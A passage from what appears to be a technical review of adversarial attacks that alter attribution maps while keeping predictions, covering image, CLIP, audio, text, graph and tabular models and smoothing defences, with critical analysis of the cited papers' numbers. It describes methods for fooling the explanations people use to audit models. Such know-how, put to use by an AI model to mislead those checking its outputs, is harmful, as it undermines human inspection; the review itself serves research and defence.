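| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.010 → 0.034 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ → 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ → 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.010 → 0.033 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ → 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ → 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.010 → 0.033 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ → 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ → 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

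(The published table has 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the last input error. This is almost certainly a misprint for 3.3 × 10⁻², since the error at 40,000 queries was 2.7 × 10⁻².)

#### How large is the change to the image?

These input errors appear to be mean squared errors, like those in the paper's graphs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.033 means a typical change of 46 steps on the 0–255 scale, which would be plainly visible. But pretrained ImageNet networks usually divide each input value by about 0.23. If Tamam and colleagues measured the error after this rescaling, the typical change is about 10 steps, which better fits their description of the perturbation as barely noticeable. Either way, some values changed by more than 8 steps, so the attack on ImageNet exceeded the usual dense budget.

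An attacker without gradients may need less change than this. Tamam and colleagues list closeness to the original image among their goals, but their loss has no term for it. The input error was also nearly the same for all four networks at every stage, although the CIFAR-100 images have far fewer values. This suggests that the search settings, not the difficulty of the task, determined the size of the perturbation.

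The later queries helped little. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the map error fell by about a third between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, while the input error more than tripled. In many runs the map stopped improving after roughly 25,000 queries. An attacker who wanted a small perturbation could stop there or add a penalty on its size.

#### How close did the maps get?

The map errors are small in absolute terms but close to the size of the average score, if each map sums to 1. The average score in a 224 × 224 map is then about 0.00002. A mean squared error of 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ corresponds to a typical error of 0.000028 per pixel, or 1.4 times the average score. By the same calculation, the final error for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 is about 0.9 times the average score. Average errors this large are hard to reconcile with the claim that the attack can produce any target map.

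The best runs did better, with Tamam and colleagues putting the error for VGG-16 on ImageNet at about 10⁻¹⁰ for most search settings and every method except guided backpropagation. That corresponds to a typical error of half the average score. Their example maps do resemble the targets. They noticed that a smaller distance didn't always make an attack more convincing, and suggested looking for a better measure.

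The gradient was the easiest explanation to manipulate in all four settings. Guided backpropagation was the hardest on VGG-16 and MobileNet, and its map error on VGG-16 with ImageNet was about ten times that of the other methods. Tamam and colleagues call it the most robust method, but on Inception-v3 it was about as easy to manipulate as the gradient, and in the genetic search by Huang and colleagues it was one of the least robust methods on MNIST. Squared error may also make it look more robust than it is. A map that concentrates its score on few pixels has larger individual scores, so a mismatch of the same relative size produces a larger squared error.

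### What a query costs

The genetic search was also a black-box attack. It tested 1,000 candidates in each of 500 rounds, using ten times as many queries as AttaXAI. That was probably more than necessary. On one face image, the correlation between the maps levelled off after about 300 rounds, and increasing the population beyond 500 candidates made little difference, so around 150,000 queries might have been enough.

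The explanation method determines how long those queries take. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, Huang and colleagues timed how long it took to compute and compare 1,000 maps:

| Explanation method | MNIST | CelebA (faces) | 500 rounds on one face image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.02 s | 0.06 s | 31 seconds |
| Integrated gradients | 0.05 s | 0.28 s | 2.3 minutes |
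| SHAP | 26 s | 693 s | 4.0 days |
| LIME | 99 s | 740 s | 4.3 days |

LIME and SHAP are slow because each map requires many evaluations of the network. If the system computes the explanations, its owner runs those evaluations and the attacker still counts one query per map, but the attacker has to wait for the results. If each LIME map uses 1,000 altered copies of the image, 500,000 maps take 500 million evaluations. The delay gives some practical protection, but it doesn't make the required perturbation any larger.

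### Borrowing features from another image

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, avoid the search altogether. Their attack, eXIAA, changes the image in a single step:

1. Find the class to which the network gives the second-highest probability for the original image. For a picture of a dog, this might be "cat".
2. From a collection of pictures of that class, take the one that the network classifies most confidently, $\bar x$.
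3. Compute the attribution map of $\bar x$ and select a chosen share of its positively scored values, starting with the highest.
4. At those positions, replace the original value $x_i$ with $(1-\alpha)x_i + \alpha \bar x_i$, and leave the rest alone.

Pesce and colleagues reason that features from the class most easily confused with the original will disturb the explanation most. On CIFAR-10, images from the runner-up class disturbed explanations at least as much as images from any other class.

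The attacker needs the second image's explanation but not the original's. Choosing the second image takes one prediction query per candidate, but the attacker can reuse the results for later attacks. However, the attack is untargeted, and the procedure doesn't check whether the explanation changed or the predicted label stayed the same.

Since α multiplies the difference between two pixel values, no value can change by more than α on a scale from 0 to 1. At α = 0.03, the limit is 7.65 steps out of 255, just under the dense attack's budget of 8. If the attack also changes at most 20% of the values, the ℓ2 size for a 224 × 224 colour image is at most 5.2, compared with 12.2 for the dense attack. At α = 0.15, the limits rise to 38 steps and an ℓ2 size of 26.

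#### The attack against Gaussian noise

The experiments used ImageNet pictures and two networks, ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16. The latter is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and learns how they relate to one another. The three explanation methods were the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference inputs. The damage measure adds up the absolute changes in all scores and divides by the total absolute score of the original map. Each cell gives the change for eXIAA, followed by the change for Gaussian noise at the same settings:

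| Network and explanation | α = 0.03, 1% of features | α = 0.03, 20% | α = 0.15, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient | 25% / 22% | 56% / 46% | 82% / 74% |
| ResNet-18, integrated gradients | 14% / 18% | 52% / 46% | 100% / 90% |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 12% / 15% | 49% / 42% | 92% / 83% |
| ViT-B/16, gradient | 22% / 9% | 58% / 30% | 119% / 75% |
| ViT-B/16, integrated gradients | 12% / 4% | 49% / 18% | 116% / 65% |
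| ViT-B/16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 26% / 11% | 89% / 41% | 169% / 105% |

The attack changed the confidence by an average of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points in the first column, 0.9 to 1.5 in the second and 6 to 10 in the third. Noise changed it less than half as much in every case. With 80% of the features and α = 0.15, the attack on ResNet-18 changed the confidence by 14 to 17 points, so it no longer left the prediction nearly unchanged.

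At every setting in the table for ViT-B/16, eXIAA did considerably more damage than noise at equal α, which supports Pesce and colleagues' conclusion for that model that eXIAA significantly outperforms noise. On ResNet-18, its advantage is small and often disappears with few features. With 1% of the features, noise changed the integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP maps more than eXIAA did at all five values of α. With 5%, noise changed them more in eight of the ten cases.

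Equal α doesn't mean an equal change to the image either. Pesce and colleagues plot SSIM and describe the altered images as highly similar to the originals, but at the same settings these images differ slightly more from the originals than the noisy ones do. Part of the small advantage on ResNet-18 may therefore come from a larger perturbation.

Noise also does well when the change in the map is measured relative to the change in the prediction. For all six combinations of network and explanation, some noise setting changed the map more, and the confidence less, than eXIAA did at α = 0.03 with 20% of the features. Those noise settings had an α two to four times as large, so the attack's benefit, if any, is that it changes the image less. At the same 20% share, noise needs an α 1.4 to 1.9 times as large to match the attack's effect on the map on ResNet-18, and about three times as large on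 ViT-B/16.

The damage measure doesn't rescale the maps, so doubling every score counts as a 100% change even though the ranking and the top-k overlap stay the same. It is therefore unclear how many of the highest-scored features eXIAA displaces.

### Building the attack on a different model

An attacker who can't query the target at all can compute a perturbation on another network, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the target. *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (Zheng, Li and Liu, 2026) reports high transfer rates for A-SAGE, an attack on vision transformers. A-SAGE has full access to the surrogate and combines three objectives: making the surrogate misclassify the image, spreading its attention evenly over the patches, and lowering the LRP scores of the originally important patches while raising the others.

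The budget was an ℓ∞ size of 16/255, twice the usual dense budget, and each attack took 12 steps. Zheng and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet pictures that all the networks had originally classified correctly. These are the shares that the target networks misclassified:

| Surrogate | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B | TNT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-S | 79.4% | 91.2% | 81.5% | 49.7% |
| DeiT-B, distilled version | 67.1% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 43.8% |
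| ConViT-B | 54.9% | 80.1% | 64.2% | 27.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | (surrogate) | 46.0% | 40.6% | 21.6% |

ResNet-50 is convolutional, while all the other networks are vision transformers. Transfer to ResNet-50 was much weaker and depended heavily on the surrogate. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, an older attack that targets only the prediction fooled ResNet-50 35% of the time, more often than the newer attack did.

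Success here means that the label changed, so these rates don't measure manipulation that preserves the prediction, or how often a false explanation transferred. Zheng and colleagues claim that false explanations do transfer, but they measured the change in the map only on surrogates, where the cosine similarity between the old and new LRP maps centred on zero. For other networks they show only one example, a picture of an espresso, where the attention shifts towards the background on one network and to the coffee's smooth, round surface on another.

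Adding the explanation objectives made the misclassification transfer better. With the distilled DeiT-B as the surrogate, the average success rate on two convolutional networks rose from 30.6% with the classification objective alone to 39.9% with all three objectives. Most of the transfer therefore came from the classification objective.

There is less evidence on perturbations built to change explanations, and it is mixed. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) cites earlier work that found such attacks transfer little, and therefore proposes averaging several explanation methods as a defence. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), perturbations computed on one image network transferred to a smaller convolutional network and, at most of the layers tested, to a vision transformer. But that attack targeted scores for whole concepts,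 such as "striped", not attribution maps. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) found that text perturbations transfer between models and explanation methods, though they are less effective than direct attacks.

### The price of limited access

| Attack | Queries to the target, per image | Change per value, in steps of 255 | Control over the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, CIFAR-10 | 500,000 | Probably at most 8 | Different map, same label |
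| AttaXAI, ImageNet | 50,000 | Typically about 10, or 46 if inputs run from 0 to 1 | Map moves towards a chosen target, same label |
| eXIAA, α = 0.03 | One explanation, plus predictions to choose the second image | At most 8 | Different map, label not checked |
| A-SAGE | None | At most 16 | Different label, map on the target not measured |

An attacker without gradients doesn't necessarily need to change a small image more to scramble its map. Within a radius of 0.03, the genetic search reduced the average correlation between the CIFAR-10 maps to 0.02 and kept the label. The attacker needs more queries instead. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which an attacker with enough queries finds nearly the right direction in 3,072 dimensions.

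Reproducing a chosen map on a large image is probably harder without gradients. AttaXAI used 50,000 queries, while the white-box attack of Dombrowski and colleagues took at most 1,500 gradient steps, and AttaXAI's maps still seem to have been some way from their targets on average. How much more input change is needed is unknown, because neither attack looks for the smallest perturbation. Finding out would require running both attacks on the same image pairs, stopping each at the same map error and output error, and comparing the perturbation sizes. Both teams used VGG-16 and random ImageNet pairs, so the experiment would need little new setup.

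## Does the required change differ for text, audio and other kinds of data?

Attackers can also change explanations of predictions about music, text, tables and graphs while the prediction stays the same. But a budget of 8/255 has no counterpart in most of these data. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can't replace a word by a small amount or add a tenth of an edge to a graph. Each kind of data needs its own unit of change:

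| Data | What the attacker changes | How researchers limit the change |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Pixel values | ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ0 size |
| Sound | The strength of each frequency at each moment | A hearing threshold that depends on the rest of the sound |
| Text | Whole words | Share of words replaced, similarity of meaning, fluency |
| Graphs | Edges between nodes | Number of edges added or removed |
| Tables | Entries with different units | A fraction of each column's usual spread |

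The sizes in different rows can't be converted into one another. Comparing each attack with random changes of the same size gives a result that can be compared across rows, because it shows how much an attacker gains by choosing the change deliberately. Few of the studies outside image classification make this comparison.

### Models that match images with text

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns images and texts into vectors of the same length. To classify an image, it picks the text, such as "bench" or "ground", whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the vector for the whole image. It also produces a vector for each patch of the image. Developers compare these patch vectors with the vector for one text to get a score per patch, and use the scores as an attribution map. This map shows how well each patch matches the text, not how much the patch contributed to the prediction.

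Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attack these maps with a method called X-Shift. The prediction depends on the whole-image vector and the map on the patch vectors, so the attacker tries to move the second without moving the first. The main loss is

$$L_{\text{map}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top } K} s_i + \frac{\alpha}{P-K}\sum_{i \notin \text{top } K} s_i$$

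where $s_i$ is the similarity between patch $i$ and a text that the attacker chose, and $P$ is the number of patches. Lowering this loss makes the $K$ best-matching patches match the chosen text better and the others worse. A second loss keeps the original label, a third makes each patch match the chosen text better than any other text, and a fourth is meant to concentrate the map on few patches. (As printed, the fourth would spread the map out, and the update step would raise the total loss. Both are probably sign errors in the paper.)

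After each step, X-Shift keeps only the $k$ largest changes and undoes the rest. Babadi and Karimipour don't give the value of $k$. In one comparison they also limit each change to 4/255, half the usual dense budget, so the ℓ2 size of the total change to a 224 × 224 colour image is at most 6.1. The attack is white-box because it needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which in practice requires the model's weights. Babadi and Karimipour call it grey-box because it doesn't modify the model.

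#### How far the maps move

Babadi and Karimipour measure the overlap between maps as the number of top patches that both maps share, divided by the number that are in the top set of either map. This measure is stricter than top-k overlap. If it equals $J$, the share of top patches that stay in the top set is $2J/(1+J)$. The table gives both, with the second in brackets:

| CLIP version | ImageNet | MS-COCO | Flickr30k |
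|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.49 (66%) | 0.61 (76%) | 0.84 (91%) |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.45 (62%) | 0.56 (71%) | 0.87 (93%) |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.55 (71%) | 0.58 (74%) | 0.73 (84%) |

On ImageNet, the attack displaced roughly a third of the top patches. On Flickr30k, a set of photographs with captions, it displaced between 7% and 16%. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that an attacker can manipulate CLIP's explanations arbitrarily. The paper also has no random-noise baseline, so some of the displacement may not depend on which perturbation was chosen. These figures appear to refer to the map for the attacker's text. Someone checking the prediction "bench" would look at the map for "bench", which may have changed by a different amount.

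The class probabilities changed by at most 0.004, but this is weak evidence that the output was stable, because attacks in the same paper that did change the label moved the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. These small shifts suggest that the probabilities were spread almost evenly over the candidate texts. CLIP normally multiplies its similarities by about 100 before the softmax, but the published loss leaves this factor out.

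Those other attacks were standard attacks on predictions with a budget of 128/255, half the pixel range. They moved the maps further than X-Shift did in all eight comparisons. The overlap was 0.06 to 0.38 on ViT-B/32, against 0.50 for X-Shift, and 0.15 to 0.20 on ViT-L/14, against 0.23. Babadi and Karimipour nevertheless argue that such attacks can't reproduce X-Shift's effect on explanations even with much larger budgets. The standard attacks didn't keep the label, but they weren't designed to. A fairer test would give both kinds of attack the same budget of 4/255.

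The map loss, which is meant to change the map, may contribute little to the change. In a test of the separate losses, the overlap was 0.79 with all of them, 0.82 with the map loss alone and 0.72 with only the label and patch-margin losses. A lower overlap means a larger change, so the map changed most without the map loss. The accompanying text reports the opposite. The rows of the table may have been swapped, but the version with the largest map change also ended up least similar to the attacker's text, which a swap wouldn't explain.

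How well perturbations transferred between CLIP versions depended on which version they were computed on. Perturbations computed on ViT-B/32 gave an overlap of 0.59 on ViT-B/16, almost as low as the 0.58 on ViT-B/32 itself. Perturbations computed on ViT-L/14 gave overlaps of 0.78 and 0.86 on the two smaller versions, compared with 0.47 on ViT-L/14 itself.

### Sounds that the music hides

In audio, the same change to the waveform can be obvious or inaudible. A loud sound masks quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, so noise that would ruin a pause in a piano piece can disappear behind drums and guitars. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, use this effect to define a budget. From the original recording, they compute a masking threshold $T(x)$, the level in decibels below which added sound should be inaudible, and penalise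 only the part of the perturbation above it:

$$L_{\text{audible}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; 20\log_{10}|\mathcal{F}(\delta)| - T(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}(\delta)$ is the strength of the perturbation at each frequency. Suppose the threshold is 60 decibels in one frequency band and 20 in another. The attacker can then use 100 times as much amplitude in the first band as in the second without any penalty. An ℓ∞ limit on the waveform doesn't distinguish between frequency bands. However, the penalty is soft, so the attacker may exceed the threshold if doing so changes the map enough. A component 6 decibels above the threshold adds 36 to the average. Kitłowski and colleagues also set a hard limit on the waveform's amplitude but don't give its value.

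Two more losses reduce the cosine similarity between the old and new maps and keep the predicted label. The models were three detectors of AI-generated songs: VGGish, which is convolutional, and AST and SpecTTTra, which are transformers. The explanations were Grad-CAM and LRP maps over time and frequency. Kitłowski and colleagues attacked 100 randomly chosen recordings and compared their method with ordinary PGD under an ℓ∞ limit and with a version of X-Shift for audio. They then scored the altered recordings with software that estimates how people would judge the sound quality. These are the medians for three of the six measures:

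| Model | Attack | PESQ (best 4.5) | ViSQOL (best 5) | PEAQ (best 0, worst −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | PGD | 2.77 | 3.80 | −3.39 |
| AST | X-Shift | 3.87 | 4.46 | −1.80 |
| AST | Masking threshold | 4.06 | 4.64 | −2.00 |
| SpecTTTra | PGD | 2.76 | 3.79 | −3.39 |
| SpecTTTra | X-Shift | 3.74 | 4.48 | −2.10 |
| SpecTTTra | Masking threshold | 3.77 | 4.15 | −2.55 |
| VGGish | PGD | 2.84 | 3.86 | −3.37 |
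| VGGish | X-Shift | 3.78 | 4.31 | −2.16 |
| VGGish | Masking threshold | 4.43 | 4.89 | −0.41 |

The masking threshold clearly helps compared with PGD, but the paper's word for these perturbations, "inaudible", fits only the VGGish results. On the PEAQ scale, −1 means a difference is audible but not annoying, −2 slightly annoying and −3 annoying. By that measure, the typical perturbation against AST was slightly annoying and the one against SpecTTTra was worse. X-Shift, which has no model of hearing, scored better on PEAQ than the masking threshold against both models. The experiment didn't include a listening test, which would settle the matter.

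It is also unclear how far the maps moved, because Kitłowski and colleagues report only rankings. For each recording, they ranked the nine combinations of model and attack by

$$\Big(1 - \frac{C + T}{2}\Big) \times Q$$

where $C$ is the cosine similarity of the two maps, $T$ is their top-10 overlap and $Q$ is the sound quality from 0 to 1. The score is zero if the label changes. An attack that leaves a cosine similarity of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.3 scores 0.6 with perfect quality but 0.48 with a quality of 0.8, so an attack can rank higher just because it sounds better. AST was the easiest model to attack, with an average rank of 3.0, followed by VGGish at 4.2 and SpecTTTra at 7.8. Kitłowski and colleagues conclude that attention-based models are more vulnerable to having their maps steered in a particular direction, yet by their own ranking an attention-based model was also the most resistant.

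The type of music mattered too. The ten recordings with the highest scores, which were the easiest to manipulate, were dense, with energy across a wide range of frequencies, as in rock and electronic music. The ten with the lowest scores, the hardest to manipulate, had frequent silences and large differences in loudness, as in classical and acoustic music. We would expect this if masking determines the budget, since silence provides almost no masking. With ten recordings in each group, other differences between the genres could also have contributed.

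### Replacing words

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector of several hundred numbers. The gradient map contains a slope for each number, and adding up the absolute values of these slopes gives a score for the word. An attacker can't follow the slopes in small steps, because a point between two word vectors usually doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker has to replace one word with another instead, so text attacks resemble sparse image attacks, which change a few values by a lot.

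Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, start with the words that matter most to the prediction. They try up to 50 near-synonyms for each, discard candidates that change the label, the part of speech or too much of the meaning, and keep the candidate whose map differs most from the original. Their baseline picks a random candidate that passes the same tests. For DistilBERT, a small language model, and integrated gradients, these are the average Spearman correlations between the old and new maps, with the attack first and the random choice second:

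| Share of words replaced | SST-2 (film review sentences) | AG News (news items) | IMDB (full film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.69 / 0.71 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 / 0.64 | 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.53 / 0.61 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 / 0.59 | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.41 / 0.50 |
| 30–40% | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.49 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 / 0.47 | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.33 / 0.41 |

Sinha and colleagues emphasise that the correlation falls by more than 20% when fewer than 10% of the words change, but random replacement accounts for more than half of that fall on SST-2 and nearly all of it on IMDB. For LIME, random replacement sometimes changed the explanation more than the attack did. LIME also draws random samples, 500 per text here, so two maps of the same unaltered text would differ somewhat, by an amount the experiment doesn't measure.

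The replacements are often easy to notice. For example, "it's slow very, very slow" became "it's slow crucially, highly lent". Sinha and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Perplexity rose from 131 to about 286 on SST-2, and from 76 to about 240 on AG News. Replacing four words also lowered DistilBERT's average confidence on SST-2 from 97% to 82%, although the confidence of RoBERTa, a larger model, stayed at 98%.

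#### Stronger text attacks

The black-box attack in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* blanks out each word in turn and ranks the words by how much this changes the attribution map, rather than the prediction. It then goes down the list and tries 15 synonyms for each word, keeping the one that changes the map most without changing the label. On six kinds of model and five data sets, this changed the maps considerably more than random synonyms did. Even perturbations computed for a different model or explanation method lowered the Pearson correlation between the original and new maps by up to about 0.4 more than random replacement did when roughly 10% of the words changed. The choice of synonym mattered more than the choice of word, since the attack was almost as strong with a random word order but barely better than chance with random synonyms.

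The similarity in meaning between the original and altered texts, measured with a sentence encoder that turns each text into one vector, was above 0.7 in most cases. Texts with that score can still differ in content. In one news item, the attack replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", "location" with "places" and "romania" with "rumania". A reader would probably notice the different politician but miss the new spelling of Romania. The correlation between the attribution maps fell to −0.07, while the model's confidence in the label "World" only went from 99% to 97%.

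An attacker can also prepare a fixed list of word replacements and apply it to new texts without querying the model. On film reviews, the list replaced "good" with "decent" and "movie" with "cinematographic". The list did more damage than random replacement but less than the full attack.

Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, get more natural replacements by hiding the word and asking a language model to fill the gap. They also change the question from how much the map moves to how much it moves per unit of change in the text:

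$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde s}\; \frac{d\big(h(\tilde s),\, h(s)\big)}{d_{\text{text}}(\tilde s,\, s)}$$

The constant $k$ is the text version of the Lipschitz constant λ. It divides the difference between two attribution maps, which ranges from 0 for identical maps to 1 for opposite ones, by the change in the text. This change is either the difference in meaning according to a sentence encoder or the relative increase in perplexity. In the shortest example, "press the delete key" becomes "hit the delete key". The similarity in meaning is 0.98, but the correlation between the maps drops to −0.05, so $k$ is 30. The older attack produced "newspaper the delete key", with a similarity of 0.80, a correlation of 0.60 and a $k$ of 1.1.

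The example shows that one inconspicuous word can be enough, but that word makes up a quarter of the sentence, and a correlation over a handful of scores changes easily. Across longer texts, the new attack raised $k$ by 30–50% for most models when the distance between texts was measured by meaning, and by 50–150% when it was measured by perplexity. Perplexity is an awkward denominator, though, because the distance is negative if the altered text is more fluent than the original.

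All of these experiments used text classifiers, the largest with about 125 million parameters, so the results don't show how many words an attacker would have to change in a prompt to a current large language model.

### Adding an edge to a graph

A graph consists of nodes, such as people or atoms, and edges that connect them. A graph neural network classifies a node by repeatedly combining its information with that of its neighbours. The explanation usually scores the edges and shows the top $k$. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, give the example of a social-network user whom the model correctly labels as malicious because of links to other malicious users. If an attacker adds links to ordinary users, the label may stay the same while the explanation ranks those new links as the most important.

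An attacker could trivially change the original explanation by deleting the edges in it, so Li and colleagues require all of those edges to stay in the graph. The attack must also keep the label, add or remove no more than a fixed number of edges, and leave the distribution of edges per node nearly unchanged. The attacker knows which edges the explanation contains and what loss the explanation method minimises, but not the edges' scores or the method's internal parameters.

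No known algorithm can efficiently find the best set of edges to change in every case (the problem is NP-hard), so Li and colleagues use two approximations. The first scores each possible edge change by its effect on the explanation method's loss. The second simulates how the method learns its scores and looks for edge changes that lower the scores of edges in the original explanation. Changing only two edges could replace 70% of the edges in the explanation. It could also replace half of the explanation from another type of method, which the attack wasn't designed for.

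One edge can have such a wide effect because adding it also changes the weights of existing edges. In a common design, the weight of an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ is the number of node $i$'s neighbours plus one. If a node has three neighbours and gains a fourth, $d_i$ rises from 4 to 5 and the weights of its three old edges each fall by 11%.

The 70% figure is one strong result, not an average over all the experiments. The relative size of a two-edge change also depends on the graph. Two edges would be 10% of the bonds in a molecule with 20, but a tiny fraction of the links in a social network with thousands, although the affected node itself may have only a few links.

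In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) give the attacker full access to the model and the explanation method. Their attack, GXAttack, treats each possible edge change as a probability so that it can use gradients to choose which edges to change. It balances changing the explanation against keeping the prediction the same. They designed it for an explanation method called PGExplainer, but report that it also damages explanations from Grad-CAM and two other methods. An earlier test, which they use as a contrast, flipped 20% of the edges at random and kept only the graphs whose prediction didn't change. In any graph with more than about ten edges, changing two well-chosen edges would be a smaller change than flipping 20% of them.

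### Changing a row in a table

The columns of a table can have different units, so a single ℓ∞ budget makes little sense. Adding 0.1 might be negligible for a packet size in bytes and enormous for a delay in seconds. Columns that contain only 0 or 1 can't change slightly. Counting changed entries avoids the problem of units but doesn't measure how much each entry changes. The sparse attack GrID changed a dozen or so entries per row, and each could change a lot.

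*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) instead scales each change to the spread of the column's values. The data describe network traffic in 39 columns, and the models classify each row as an attack or normal traffic. Tolay randomly changes nine continuous columns, such as the data rate and the average packet size. The size of the changes is a set fraction of the column's interquartile range, the range covered by the middle half of its values. Tolay keeps a changed row only if the label stays the same and the model's confidence moves by no more than five percentage points.

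The explanations are SHAP values for tree-based models, which classify a row by a series of yes-or-no questions. The table gives the average overlap of the five highest-scored features, measured in the same strict way as for CLIP:

| Size of change, as a share of the interquartile range | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 1% | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
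| 2% | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Replacing one of the five top features gives an overlap of 0.67, so the XGBoost figure of 0.82 corresponds to losing one top feature in roughly half of the cases after a random change of 0.5%. The features mostly kept their order, with average rank correlations above 0.95 after a 1% change. Averages over all rows hide a difference between the classes. For the decision tree, the cosine similarity between the old and new scores was 0.999 for normal traffic but 0.91 for network attacks, which a security analyst is more likely to investigate.

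Tolay limits the changed values to a realistic range for each column but doesn't require the columns to be consistent with one another. For example, a row's average packet size could exceed its maximum. Real traffic couldn't produce such a row, so an attacker who can only alter the traffic may be unable to cause some of the measured instability.

Tolay's changes are also random, with at most ten tries per row, rather than chosen by an adversary. Huang and colleagues' image searches showed that random sampling can miss most of the damage an attacker could do with changes of the same size. Tolay's figures also don't apply to neural networks, because they come from tree models, whose output jumps when an input value crosses a threshold and is constant everywhere else.

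## How much more change do smoothing and robust training force on the attacker?

In the max example, lowering the softplus sharpness β from 100 to 10 forces an attacker to change each input ten times as much for the same effect on the attribution map. Developers seek a similar effect in real networks either by computing the map differently for the same network or by retraining the network so that its ordinary maps become more stable. Both approaches make attacks less successful in most tests. But the tests usually fix the maximum input change or the number of attack steps and compare the damage, so they rarely show by what factor the required change grows. Some also use an attack that ignores the defence, but only an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can show how well it works.

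### Smoothing the map but not the network

β-smoothing, a method from Dombrowski and colleagues, uses two versions of the network. The original ReLU version makes the prediction. A copy with the same weights, but with softplus in place of every ReLU, produces the map. A β of around 1 worked well in their experiments.

SmoothGrad blurs the kinks too, because it averages the maps of noisy copies of the input. For a network with a single ReLU, $f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(w \cdot x)$, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent:

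$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim p_\beta}\big[\nabla f(x - \eta)\big] = \nabla f_{\beta/\|w\|}(x), \qquad p_\beta(\eta) = \frac{\beta}{(e^{\beta\eta/2} + e^{-\beta\eta/2})^2}$$

The left side is the average gradient under noise of size η along the direction of $w$, and the right side is the gradient of the softplus version with sharpness $\beta/\|w\|$. A ReLU has slope 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its average slope is the probability that the noisy input is positive. For noise drawn from $p_\beta$, that probability is exactly the slope of softplus. $p_\beta$ looks almost normal, with a standard deviation of about 1.8/β.

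The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, and the formula suggests this is because no single noise level matches one softplus sharpness β for every neuron. To match β = 1, the noise needs a standard deviation of 1.8 for a neuron whose weights have length 1, but only 0.18 for a neuron whose weights have length 10. The maps still looked similar in practice.

The two methods differ more in how much computation they need. β-smoothing takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while SmoothGrad takes one of each for every noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* that this sampling approximates the intended average with limited precision. In the max example at $x_1 = x_2$, each noisy copy gives all the attribution to one feature or the other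 with equal probability. Feature 1's average share should be 0.5, but the estimate has a standard error of 0.16 with 10 copies and 0.07 with 50.

#### Attacks on the smoothed map itself

Dombrowski and colleagues first smoothed the maps of images they had already manipulated. Lowering β, or adding more noise in SmoothGrad, restored the original maps for every explanation method they tried. But those attacks had targeted the unsmoothed maps, so the result is weak evidence of how well smoothing works against an attacker who expects it.

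They then ran 100 adaptive, targeted attacks each on the ordinary, SmoothGrad and β-smoothed versions of the gradient and LRP. SmoothGrad averaged 10 noisy copies, and β was 0.8. The attacks on smoothed maps mostly ended further from the target map by all three measures (mean squared error, SSIM and Pearson correlation), even though they changed the image at least as much as the attacks on ordinary maps. An attacker therefore needs a larger perturbation to get equally close to the target, but the experiment doesn't show how much larger, because it held neither the map error nor the image change fixed.

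The evidence that smoothing raises the required change is stronger for SmoothGrad and β-smoothed LRP than for the β-smoothed gradient. The attack on the β-smoothed gradient ran for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00025, compared with 1,500 steps at 0.001 for the ordinary gradient, so a longer attack might have come closer to the target. For LRP, the steps and learning rate were the same with and without β-smoothing, and smoothing still helped. The attacks on SmoothGrad ran for the full 1,500 steps, with a higher learning rate than the attacks on ordinary maps.

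#### Does a smoothed map still describe the network?

The max function has a gradient of (1, 0) at (0.9, 0.1), because only the first value affects the output. With β = 10, the smoothed map gives feature 1 a share of 0.9997, which is nearly the same. With β = 1, the share is 0.69, so almost a third of the attribution goes to a feature that has no local effect. If the inputs must stay between 0 and 1, feature 1's share can't exceed 0.73 at β = 1. An attacker then can't move the share from 0.9 to 0.1, but only because the map can't assign a share of 0.9.

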